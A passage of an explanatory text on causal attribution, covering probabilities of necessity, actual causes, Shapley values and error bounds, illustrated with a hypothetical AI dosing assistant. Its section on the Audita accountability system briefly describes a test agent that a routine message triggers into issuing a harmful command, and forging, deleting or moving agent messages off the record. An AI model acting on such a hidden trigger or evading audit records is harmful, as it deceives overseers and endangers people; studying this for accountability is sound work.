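Climate scientists also have to explain single events. They cannot re-run a summer without greenhouse gases, so they use climate models to simulate many years with and without human influence, and compare how often an extreme event occurs. They had long called the excess share the "fraction of attributable risk". In *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events*, Alexis Hannart, Judea Pearl and colleagues (2016) showed that this fraction equals the probability of necessity under the same assumptions as in the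 dosing case.

Hannart and colleagues used the European heatwave of 2003 as their main example. An earlier study by Peter Stott and colleagues had found with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a hot summer. Hannart and colleagues found that emissions were very probably a necessary cause of the heatwave but almost certainly not a sufficient one. If emissions raise the yearly chance of a heatwave from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, for example, the probability of necessity is 0.75 and the probability of sufficiency is only 0.003. Most summers would still have no such heatwave, but any that occurred would probably not have happened without the emissions.

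Across the clinics, the faulty feed was similarly necessary for perhaps half of the overdoses that occurred with both faults present, yet more than 99% of the recommendations that used it did no harm. A vendor could accurately cite the feed's low probability of sufficiency, while an injured patient could accurately cite its high probability of necessity.

The answer also depends on how investigators define the event. A warmer climate usually multiplies the chance of a record-breaking summer by more than it multiplies the chance of a hot one. A stricter definition therefore tends to raise the probability of necessity and lower the probability of sufficiency. The clinics could likewise get a different answer if they counted only doses above three times the safe limit.

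### When exposed people were already at higher risk

The calculation from the clinics' rates assumes that the faulty feed reached patients as if at random. But the feed may have carried readings mostly from wards with sicker patients. That would be confounding, because how sick patients were would affect both who was exposed to the faulty feed and who was harmed. If those patients would have had 9 overdoses per 1,000 with correct readings, instead of 6.8, the probability of necessity would be (15 − 9) / 15, or 0.40.

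Tian and Pearl's general bounds allow for confounding by combining ordinary records with an experiment:

(h − h₀) / b ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − h₀ − n) / b

The symbols are all shares of the whole group:

- h is the share who suffered the harm in ordinary conditions;
- h₀ is the share who would suffer it if nobody had the cause, which comes from the experiment;
- b is the share who had the cause and suffered the harm;
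- n is the share who had neither.

A lower bound below 0 becomes 0, and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1. If the cause never protects anyone, the lower bound is the exact probability.

The combination can determine the probability of causation exactly. In Ann's case, the trial alone shows only that the probability that aspirin cured her is between 0.6 and 1. Dawid and colleagues then suppose that, when people choose for themselves whether to take aspirin, 12% of the whole group take none and recover. The trial found that only 12% of people would recover without aspirin, so the people who took none and recovered account for all of them. So nobody who took aspirin would have recovered without it, and the probability that it cured Ann is 1.

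A small change in the trial's figure can remove this certainty. If 10% of the group took aspirin and recovered, a trial figure of 14% instead of 12% would reduce the lower bound from 1 to 0.8.

Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a less extreme example about a vaccine. A simulated trial with 3,000 people showed only that between 5% and 52% of people would be infected without the vaccine but not with it. Adding records of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to get vaccinated narrowed the range to between 33% and 41%.

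The clinics can't run a trial that gives patients wrong readings, but they can approximate h₀ by replay. They would take a random sample of ordinary recommendations, correct any wrong readings, run the assistant again, and allow for the overdoses that pharmacists would catch. The last step is the weakest because the clinics can't rerun the pharmacists' checks.

### What more detail about patients adds

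Investigators can often narrow the range by dividing people into groups. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, half of a population has some trait, such as a particular gene:

| Group | Response rate with exposure | Response rate without | Lowest probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 60% | 12% | 0.80 |
| Without the trait | 12% | 24% | 0 |
| Everyone, ignoring the trait | 36% | 18% | 0.50 |
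| Everyone, using the trait in the data | 36% | 18% | 0.67 |

The last row applies to someone whose trait is unknown. The bound still rises from 0.50 to 0.67, because the exposure reduces responses in people without the trait, which hides part of its effect on people with it when the two groups are averaged. The clinics could similarly divide patients by kidney function, even if they don't know it for every injured patient.

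Dividing the data too finely makes estimates less precise because each group contains fewer people. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) found that, in a simulation with 500 people, using two characteristics instead of the better one alone raised the variance of the estimated probability of necessity from 0.0071 to 0.0113.

Knowing how a cause acts can lower the upper bound. If aspirin worked entirely by changing a measurable substance in the blood, data on that substance could narrow Ann's range from 0.6–1 to 0.6–0.76. In the dosing case, the recommended dose corresponds to that substance, because the wrong unit can injure a patient only by changing the dose. This knowledge does not raise the lower bound, so it is more likely to help a defendant than a claimant.

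Researchers often draw these relationships as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Most earlier methods required a complete diagram, which investigators rarely have. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) uses whatever parts are known to limit the possible answers. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest probabilities within those limits.

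The method was tested on 1,000 simulated populations by estimating the probability of necessity and sufficiency. With six characteristics, the average range for this probability was 0.40 wide when none were used and 0.32 wide with the method. An older method that used only the best single characteristic came within 0.01 of that width, so most of the narrowing came from using any relevant characteristic at all.

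Other recent work covers causes and harms with more than two values, such as a dose that is safe, somewhat high or dangerous. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) gives the example of a company that sells a drug to prevent diabetes and wants to know how many people would stay healthy if they took it regularly, develop early signs of diabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop the full disease if they never took it. That share could be anywhere from 0 to 55% without data on family history, but at most 3.3% with it. In each of the three family-history groups, one of the three outcomes occurred in only 1 person in 30, so no more than 1 in 30 could have the whole pattern. The data were made up to illustrate the method, and real data will usually narrow the range less.

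*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, October 2026) proved that formulas proposed for such cases in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) give the narrowest possible ranges. An investigator who has only experimental and observational rates can therefore get a narrower range only with more data or another assumption.

Investigators can also avoid dividing doses into categories. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the probability of necessity to outcomes measured on a continuous scale. It finds that the range of possible values can narrow substantially even under a weak assumption, such as that people who would do badly with the cause also tend to do badly without it.

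### When nobody knows how many people were exposed

All of these calculations start from rates, and a rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. The clinics know that number because each received 10,000 recommendations, but for many AI systems nobody knows it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, regards this as the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reports of AI harms double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, or people may be using them twice as much or reporting a larger share of the harms.

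An invented example shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose 50 users of a chatbot suffer a certain harm in a year, as do 40 in every million similar people who don't use one.

| Number of users | Harms per million users | Lowest probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 50 | 0.2 |
| 2 million | 25 | 0 |

The chatbot's developer probably knows how many accounts it has, but the relevant denominator may be much smaller. If the claim is that long conversations about suicide led to self-harm, the denominator is the number of people who had such conversations.

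Hiring tools have the same problem. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants. But employers don't have to disclose when AI helps screen candidates, and no regulator counts the decisions it affects. Self-driving cars are an exception, because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven.

In medicine, the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient visit during which the system was running. Each gives a different rate. An investigator has to use the same unit for people with and without the suspected cause, or the relative risk will be meaningless. Santoro points out that even a well-measured rate for AI-assisted care doesn't show causation unless it is compared with the rate for unassisted care.

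Epidemiologists have a partial solution, the case-control study, which doesn't require the total number of users. They compare people who suffered a harm with similar people who did not, and count how many in each group had the exposure. For rare harms, the odds ratio, which is the odds of exposure in the first group divided by the odds in the second, is close to the relative risk. If 60 of 100 people who harmed themselves had used a chatbot heavily, compared with 40 of 100 similar people who had not, the odds ratio is (60/40) / (40/60), or 2.25, which gives a probability of necessity of at least 0.56.

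Confounding would be a serious problem in such a study, since people in distress may turn to chatbots more often. If they do, the 0.56 could be far too high. The method is even harder to apply to hiring, because rejected applicants often can't tell whether AI screened them.

Investigators can replay one person's case without knowing how many people the tool evaluated. An investigator with access to a hiring tool could submit a rejected application many times, change only the applicant's age, and compare how often the tool rejects each version. This could give a probability of necessity for the tool's decision, which is the probability that the tool would not have rejected this applicant if their age had been different. It would not show how many other applicants the tool had treated unfairly.

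## Dividing responsibility among several causes

The probability of necessity deals with one suspected cause at a time. The harm to the patient at clinic 3 may have had three causes: the wrong unit, the updated model and the pharmacist's missing check. The laboratory, the vendor and the clinic are each responsible for a different one, so each has a reason to blame the others. The but-for test can't always settle such a dispute, and in some simple situations it gives an answer that almost nobody would accept.

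### Where the but-for test fails

Take some simplified versions of the dosing case, in which a fault either certainly leads to an overdose or certainly doesn't.

Suppose the laboratory's unit error would have led the old model to recommend an overdose, and the vendor's updated model would have recommended the same overdose from a correct reading. Correcting either fault alone would not have prevented the overdose, so neither is a but-for cause. The laboratory and the vendor could each use this overdetermination as a defence.

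One fault can also cause a harm that another fault would otherwise have caused. Suppose the wrong unit leads the assistant to recommend an overdose at 9:00, and a nurse gives it. At 10:00 a doctor who has misread the notes prescribes the same overdose by hand, but the nurse cancels it because the patient has already had that day's dose. With the right unit, the patient would have received the doctor's overdose instead. The wrong unit therefore fails the but-for test, even though it led to the only overdose the patient received. An investigator could avoid this result by defining the harm as an overdose at 9:00. But then anything that changed the time of the dose, such as a delayed ward round, would also count as a cause.

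The but-for test counts too many omissions as causes. Suppose clinic rules required a pharmacist to check the dose, nobody did, and a check would have caught the overdose. The pharmacist's failure to check is a but-for cause, but so is the hospital director's, or a passing surgeon's. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that a causal model needs information about what normally happens as well as equations for what depends on what. Here the clinic rules supply that information, because they require checks from pharmacists and not from directors.

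### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, and later revised it. The simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A fact, or a set of facts, is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the harm both occurred.
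2. The harm would not have occurred if those facts had been different while certain other facts stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where X is the set of suspected facts, x′ is their changed values, W is the other facts that the investigator holds at their actual values w, and ¬φ means that the harm does not occur. W can be empty, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

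In the case of the overtaken doctor, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the nurse never gave the doctor's dose. Given that fact, the patient would not have had an overdose if the unit had been right, so the wrong unit is a cause. The doctor's mistake is not a cause, because the overdose does not depend on it, whichever facts the investigator holds fixed.

When the wrong unit and the update were each enough to produce the overdose, holding other facts fixed doesn't show that either fault alone was a cause. The overdose disappears only if both faults are removed, so the pair is the cause and each fault is "part of a cause". Earlier versions of the definition also let investigators imagine changes to the other facts, such as a clinic without the update, and would count each fault as a cause by itself.

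The answer depends on which facts the investigator includes in the model. In the example of the overtaken doctor, if the model left out whose dose the nurse gave, the wrong unit and the doctor's mistake would look interchangeable. A drug chart that records the amount but not the prescription it came from could therefore hide which fault caused the overdose.

Halpern accepts that nobody can prove such a definition right, and one of his examples shows where it may differ from the law. Two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg of a pollutant into a river, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the definition, only the larger polluter is a cause, because the fish would have died whatever the smaller one did. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause too.

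### The legal test of a sufficient set

Lawyers have their own solution, the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions that actually existed. The wrong unit, the patient's weak kidneys and the missing check were together enough to cause the overdose, but the weak kidneys and the missing check would not have been enough without the wrong unit. The same is true if the update replaces the wrong unit in the set. Both faults therefore pass the test, even though each would have been enough without the other.

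Whether the test identifies the right causes depends on how "sufficient" is defined. If prescribing an overdose counted as sufficient for an overdose to occur, a doctor whose prescription was overtaken by another cause would count as a cause despite having had no effect. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) therefore starts by defining sufficiency in terms of causal laws.

Courts already depart from the but-for test when it leads to absurd results. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered businesses insured against losses from disease within a certain distance, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its COVID-19 restrictions anyway because of cases elsewhere. The court held that every case in the country by the date of a restriction was an equally effective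 cause of it, although no single case was necessary or sufficient. It also declined to weigh local cases against all the others because doing so would be unworkable. The ruling concerned insurance contracts, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat an injury from an AI system. But the reasoning would suit a model that became dangerous through many small training changes, none of which mattered much alone.

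### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions say only whether something was a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also measure how close it came to deciding the outcome alone. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on this one. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

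In the dosing case, if either the wrong unit or the update was enough to cause the overdose, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the harm required both a wrong dose and a missing check, each of those has a degree of 1.

The degrees need not add up to one because each is calculated separately, from how many other facts would have to change, rather than as a share of a total. They add up to 6 for the 6–5 election and to 11/6 for the 11–0 one. Chockler and Halpern also point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election gets the same degree as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although responsibility seems more diffuse in the larger one. They suggest that the Shapley value might distinguish the two.

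### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. To apply it to a harm, an investigator adds the causes one at a time, notes how much each raises the harm when it joins, and averages over every possible order. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the joint behaviour of AI agents, gives the formula for cause i as

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

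Here n is the number of causes, v(S) is the harm when only the causes in the set S are present, |S| is the number of causes in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out cause i.

Suppose the harm requires both a wrong dose and a missing check. If we add the wrong dose first, it causes no harm alone, and the missing check then adds the whole harm. If we add the missing check first, the wrong dose adds the whole harm. Averaging over the two orders gives each cause (0 + 1)/2, or 1/2, of the responsibility.

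| How the causes combine | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Harm requires a wrong dose and a missing check | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Wrong unit or update is enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Harm requires a missing check, plus either the wrong unit or the update | Check 1, unit 1/2, update 1/2 | Check 2/3, unit 1/6, update 1/6 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which is the difference between the harm with all the causes present and the harm with none. If the causes are added one at a time, in any order, their contributions sum to this difference. A cause's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders, so the Shapley values have the same sum.

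The table also shows two weaknesses. Shapley values are the same whether the harm required both causes or only one, but the degrees of responsibility differ. The missing check's share also rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the investigator lists the wrong unit and the update separately instead of as one "wrong dose". A vendor and a laboratory could therefore reduce their combined share by insisting on a longer list of causes.

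In the replay for the patient at clinic 3, the wrong unit raised the chance that the assistant recommended an overdose from 0.11 to 0.59. If a pharmacist's check would have caught 80% of overdoses, then with the right unit and a check, the chance of an overdose reaching the patient would have been 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.022. With the wrong unit and no check, it was 0.59, so the total effect of the two faults is 0.59 − 0.022 = 0.568.

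| Source of the added risk | Check catches 80% of all overdoses | Check catches 80% with the right unit, none with the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 0.288 | 0.524 |
| Missing check | 0.280 | 0.044 |
| Total | 0.568 | 0.568 |

Responsibility divides almost equally if pharmacists could have spotted the overdose whether or not the reading was wrong, but the missing check accounts for only 8% of it if they would have relied on the same wrong reading. The investigators need to find out which reading a pharmacist would have seen before anyone argues about the clinic's share.

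But-for differences would not divide responsibility fairly here. If the check catches 80% of all overdoses, correcting only the unit lowers the risk by 0.48, and making only the check lowers it by 0.47. These add up to 0.95, well over the total effect, because both include the overdoses that either remedy alone would have prevented.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires an estimate of the harm for every combination of causes. Twenty causes have more than a million combinations, so *MACIE* uses a random sample of them.

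*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) studies harm that spreads through a network, and one of its rules for dividing liability gives Shapley values. The rule gives every path from the source to the victim equal weight and divides each path's share equally among the parties on it. If a wrong reading passed from the laboratory to the vendor's assistant and then to the pharmacist, each party would bear a third. These shares are easy to calculate, but they don't depend on whether the pharmacist did the job properly.

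### Audita's signed records

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines degrees of responsibility with records that nobody can alter without detection. The system is for teams of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Every message carries its sender's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages that the sender acted on, and the effect it should have. At intervals, the system publishes a code calculated from the messages. If anyone later changed a message, the records would no longer match the code.

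After a harm, Audita sorts the evidence into three groups:

- certified messages, which pass every check;
- suspect messages, which fail at least one;
- missing messages, which receipts, the published codes or certified messages refer to but nobody can find.

Suspect messages can't count against anyone. Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the harm, which excludes overtaken causes. It then applies Halpern's 2015 definition to calculate degrees of responsibility and confirms each cause by replay. Du and Chen prove that this method and the NESS test identify the same causes when an extra fault never prevents a harm, as in all their test cases.

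When messages are missing, a degree of responsibility becomes a range. Audita computes the degree for every way of filling the gaps that fits the certified evidence, and reports the lowest and highest results. Suppose a command based on the wrong unit and a command from the updated model were each enough to cause the overdose, but someone deleted the second from the record. Filling the gap with that command gives the wrong unit a degree of 1/2, and leaving it out gives 1, so Audita would report a range of 1/2 to 1.

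Audita's verdict separates duty, breach, causation and harm, as the law of negligence does. For an overdose, the first three might look like this:

| Party | Duty | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Send readings in the agreed unit | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Give the dose on the chart | No | Yes |
| Pharmacist whose check would have caught the overdose | Check every dose | Yes | Yes |
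| Pharmacist whose check would have missed it | Check every dose | Yes | No |

Under Audita, the laboratory and the first pharmacist would be culpable, because culpability requires both breach and causation. A method that must name one culprit cannot describe the role of the nurse, or that of the pharmacist whose negligence made no difference.

### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. They planted faults and compared each method's answer with the true degrees of responsibility, so an error of 0 means an exact match.

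| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, an agent that made a mistake shared responsibility with another that had a duty to combine the answers properly. A judge that names one culprit would miss one of the two. But the degrees of responsibility used as correct answers came from Chockler and Halpern's definition, limited to agents that had breached a duty. Audita uses the same approach, so the scores partly measure agreement with its own definition of responsibility. With the smallest model, Shapley values also had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

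The second test used simulated accidents in a robot facility. Audita made no errors on any of the five main types, while the judges' average error was 0.30 to 0.34. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame. The judges assigned blame every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. They ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current model might do better. Still, an investigator who uses a language model to read logs should test whether it can recognise blameless accidents.

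In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because a supervisor never sent the order to halt. When the list of candidates left out the supervisor, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100% of runs. The missing pharmacist could be overlooked in the same way.

Du and Chen tested Audita by tampering with the records. Forged messages did not change its verdict when the records were signed, but the same forgeries in an unsigned copy made it blame an innocent party in all 450 attempts. When they deleted messages, the range Audita reported contained the true degree of responsibility in all 450 tests.

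Du and Chen built all these test cases themselves, and none involved a physical robot or a system in commercial use. They based the accident types on 42 public records of robot accidents, none of which was overdetermined. Whenever several failures contributed to an accident, all of them were necessary for it to happen. This suggests that the but-for test will often be enough in practice, although 42 records are too few to show that overdetermination is rare.

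Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- **Investigators can re-run every component exactly.** With a hosted model they can only compare rates. With old logs and no replay at all, Audita named the right agent in 41% of cases on the Who&When benchmark, no better than the judges' 41 to 51%.
- **All influence passes through the recorded messages.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although no party received too much. A phone call between a ward and a pharmacy would be invisible too.
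- **Nobody steals a signing key.** A thief's messages would carry the owner's signature, and Audita would attribute them to the owner.

The calculation also slows down quickly. With 8 possible causes it took about a second, and with 14 about a minute.

### Causal shares and blame

British courts weigh each party's share of causation separately from its share of blame. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a road accident case, the UK Supreme Court explained that dividing responsibility involves both the "causative potency" of each party's acts and their blameworthiness. A lower court had put the injured person's own share at 70%, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 50% by three votes to two. Judges can evidently disagree about the percentages even when they agree on the facts. In a Scottish medical negligence case, the Court of Session (2022) reviewed a judge's use of the same two factors to divide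 responsibility between two defendants.

Blame differs from responsibility partly because it depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the degree of responsibility each could have expected before firing. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have known. A vendor that never considered that an input might be in the wrong unit of measurement might have no blame based on its own beliefs, but a great deal based on what it should have known if such errors were common.

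Blame also depends on how hard the harm was to avoid. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) measure blame by multiplying the reduction in risk a person could have expected from acting differently by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of acting differently and a larger N gives that cost less weight. Suppose a pharmacist could have expected a check to reduce the risk by 0.8, and N is 10. If the check had a cost of 1, the blame is 0.72. If it meant leaving an emergency, at a cost of 9, the blame is 0.08. The formula makes the reasoning explicit, but someone still has to choose N and assign a cost to leaving an emergency.

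Friedenberg and Halpern then use Shapley values to divide a group's blame among its members. They also discuss the philosopher David Cooper's objection that some collective blame can't be divided, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. If Cooper is right, requiring the shares to add up to the whole is a mistake in such cases.

Du and Chen respond by separating causation from culpability. To show why this matters, they describe an agent that behaves normally until a colleague sends a routine message, which triggers it to issue a harmful command. The colleague's message is therefore a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 tests of this attack and a similar one, the innocent party's degree of responsibility was 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable because it had breached no duty.

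With this separation, much of the argument is about which duties to choose. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They describe Audita's output as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability, which seems right. The causal findings can still clear a party whose actions made no difference, and they show which repairs would have prevented the harm.

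Percentages may also matter less to the patient than to the defendants. Under joint and several liability, which applies in some US cases, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one responsible party. That party then has to pursue the others for their shares.

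## Carrying uncertainty through to the error bounds

A vendor or laboratory facing a claim will ask how wrong the investigators' figures could be. For the 36 injured patients without logs, the main figure is 0.54, the probability, estimated from the clinics' rates, that the faulty feed was necessary for an overdose when both faults were present. Its confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.69 accounts only for chance variation in the overdose counts.

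To get a range that allows for more than chance, the investigators should:

1. list every uncertain quantity in the calculation;
2. give each one a range or a probability distribution, and record where it came from;
3. note which quantities move together;
4. carry them all through the whole calculation, from the overdose counts to the final probability;
5. report how much each one adds to the uncertainty.

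Leaving a quantity off the list of uncertain inputs means treating it as exact. *Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification for a Radiological Plume Source Identification* (2025) uses readings from 18 detectors to estimate the source of a simulated caesium release, and assumes that investigators know when the release happened. The paper acknowledges that they often wouldn't know this, and that uncertainty about the time would widen its ranges.

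Suppose the clinics' list looks like this:

| Quantity | Best value | Range | Source of the range | Moves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdoses at each clinic, per 1,000 | 7, 9, 13 and 4 | Typical error of 1 | Chance variation in the counts | Nothing else |
| Earlier overdose rate, per 1,000 | 2 | 1 to 3 | Recount of old charts, some of them unclear | Extra overdoses at all four clinics |
| Clinic 3's exposure to the feed | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | Gaps in the laboratory's messages | Both estimated effects |

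### Combining small errors

If the errors in the inputs are small, the answer changes roughly in proportion to the change in each input. If the errors are also independent, the investigators can work out how far the answer would shift if each input were off by one standard error, square these shifts, add the squares and take the square root to get the answer's standard error. JCGM (2023), a joint committee of measurement and standards bodies, calls this the law of propagation of uncertainty. Shifts of 3 and 4 combine to 5 instead of 7, because independent errors often partly cancel.

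Correlated errors need an extra term. For two inputs, the rule is

σ² = a² + b² + 2rab,

where σ is the standard error of the answer, a and b are the movements caused by the two inputs, and r is the correlation between their errors.

The probability for the feed is f / (2 + u + f), where f is the feed's effect and u is the update's. Overestimating the feed's effect by one standard error raises the probability by 0.046, and overestimating the update's effect by one standard error lowers it by 0.035. The correlation is −0.73, so

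σ² = 0.046² + 0.035² + 2 × 0.73 × 0.046 × 0.035 = 0.0057.

The standard error is therefore 0.075, which gives the interval of 0.40 to 0.69.

An investigator who ignored the correlation would drop the last term, get a standard error of 0.058, and report a range of 0.43 to 0.66, which is too narrow. When the estimate of overdoses caused by the feed is too high, the estimate for the update is usually too low, and both errors raise the feed's probability. Although the same correlation made the sum of the two effects more certain, investigators can't assume that ignoring a correlation is cautious.

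For each of the other two inputs, the investigators repeat the least-squares calculation at both ends of its range. An earlier rate of 1 per 1,000 gives a probability of 0.58, and a rate of 3 per 1,000 gives 0.51. An exposure of 0.6 at clinic 3 gives 0.57, and an exposure of 1.0 gives 0.50. If every value in a range is equally likely, the standard error is the width of the range divided by √12.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error in the probability | Share of the total variance |
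|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in the counts | 0.075 | 87% |
| Clinic 3's exposure to the feed | 0.022 | 7% |
| Earlier overdose rate | 0.018 | 5% |
| All three | 0.080 | 100% |

The combined range is 0.54 ± 1.96 × 0.080, or about 0.39 to 0.70. This is barely wider than the previous range of 0.40 to 0.69, because the errors are squared before they are added, so the largest makes up most of the total. Knowing the earlier rate and clinic 3's exposure exactly would only bring back the previous range. The clinics could narrow the range more by collecting more weeks of overdose counts, if both faults were present for longer than the period already studied.

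### Monte Carlo simulation

The rule for small errors treats every relationship as a straight line, which can mislead when errors are large. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by repeating the whole calculation with random inputs. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out the method for calculations with any number of inputs and one output. In the dosing case, a computer would:

1. pick an earlier rate between 1 and 3 and an exposure between 0.6 and 1.0;
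2. add a random error, typically about 1 per 1,000, to each clinic's overdose rate;
3. estimate the two effects again by least squares and calculate the probability for the feed;
4. repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers.

The simulation gives a range of about 0.37 to 0.69. Both ends are slightly lower than the simple rule's 0.39 to 0.70, because the probability rises more slowly as the feed's effect grows. The difference is too small to matter here, so the investigators can report the simple rule's range and note that the simulated bounds are within 0.02 of it.

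The simulation also preserves the correlation between related quantities without a separate correction, because each run uses one earlier rate for all four clinics and estimates both effects from the same set of counts. Drawing the two effects separately from their own ranges would lose that correlation and repeat the earlier mistake.

### Keeping bounds apart from confidence intervals

Missing logs create a different kind of range. The surviving logs show only that between 25% and 85% of the injured patients had a reading in the wrong unit, and they give no reason to consider any value in that range more likely than another. Including the range in the simulation as a probability distribution adds an assumption about how likely each value is, which can make the results look better supported than they are.

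Suppose four hospitals each have bounds of 25% to 85%. If a simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely and each hospital as independent, their average will fall between 38% and 72% in 95% of runs. This range is narrower only because the simulation assumes that errors at different hospitals tend to cancel. The true average could still be 85%, for example if the same software fault deleted every log with a wrong unit at all four hospitals.

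Averaging the bounds of 25% and 85% with the confidence interval of 43% to 79% makes no sense. No evidence favours the midpoint of the bounds, 55%. The confidence interval depends on the assumption that logs are missing at random, and a reader who doubts this needs to see the bounds unchanged.

Investigators who use bounds in a further calculation should do it once with the lower bound and once with the upper. Suppose the clinics want to estimate how many of the 60 injured patients would have escaped the overdose if the unit had been right. Between 15 and 51 of them had the wrong unit, so if the 0.54 applies to each, the expected number is between 8 and 28. Replacing 0.54 with its range of 0.39 to 0.70 widens this to between 6 and 36. The clinics should report both results, so that readers can see how much of the range comes from the missing logs. Both results are rough, since the 0.54 is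 for recommendations that also came from the updated model.

The bounds on the probability of necessity are 0.54 and 1 if a wrong reading might sometimes protect a patient. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) recommends an interval that the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski devised for cases where only bounds can be estimated. It extends the bounds at each end to allow for sampling error. If the bounds are far apart, a multiplier of about 1.64 is enough for 95% confidence, instead of the usual 1.96, because the true value can't be near both ends at once. For the feed, the lower end is 0.54 − 1.64 × 0.080 = 0.41, so the interval is 0.41 to 1.

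Zhang and colleagues tested this interval in simulations where the treatment helped some people and harmed others. They compared it with an ordinary confidence interval based on the false assumption that the treatment can never prevent the outcome.

| Method | Average width, 500 people | Average width, 2,000 people | How often it contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval with the false assumption | 0.25 | 0.13 | Almost never |
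| Imbens and Manski's interval | 0.39 | 0.30 | At least 95% of the time |

With four times as many people, the ordinary interval was half as wide but still wrong. The other interval shrank much less, and the two widths imply that its width would not fall below about 0.21 however many people took part.

Wide bounds can still settle a question. Zhang and colleagues also analysed a trial in which 233 patients gargled with either licorice or sugar water before surgery. Among those who used sugar water and had a sore throat 90 minutes after reaching the recovery unit, the probability that licorice would have prevented it was between 0.58 and 1. Even the lower bound is above one half, so licorice would more likely than not have prevented the sore throat.

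### When the two effects multiply

The range of 0.39 to 0.70 also assumes that the effects of the update and the feed add. The clinics' counts don't rule out that the effects multiply, and changing the inputs to the additive model can't account for that possibility. The simplest way to deal with this structural uncertainty is to run each plausible model and compare the results.

| Form of the model | Probability for the feed, updated model in use | Probability for the feed, old model in use |
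|---|---|---|
| Effects add, earlier rate of 2 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Effects add, earlier rate estimated from the same counts | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Effects multiply | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The third row again assumes that the two faults affected the same half of clinic 2's recommendations.

For a patient exposed to both faults, it makes little difference whether the model multiplies or adds the faults' effects. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.40 to 0.71 if the effects multiply, and almost the same range if they add. The data come partly from clinic 3, where most recommendations had both faults, so any model that fits clinic 3 must give a similar answer for these patients.

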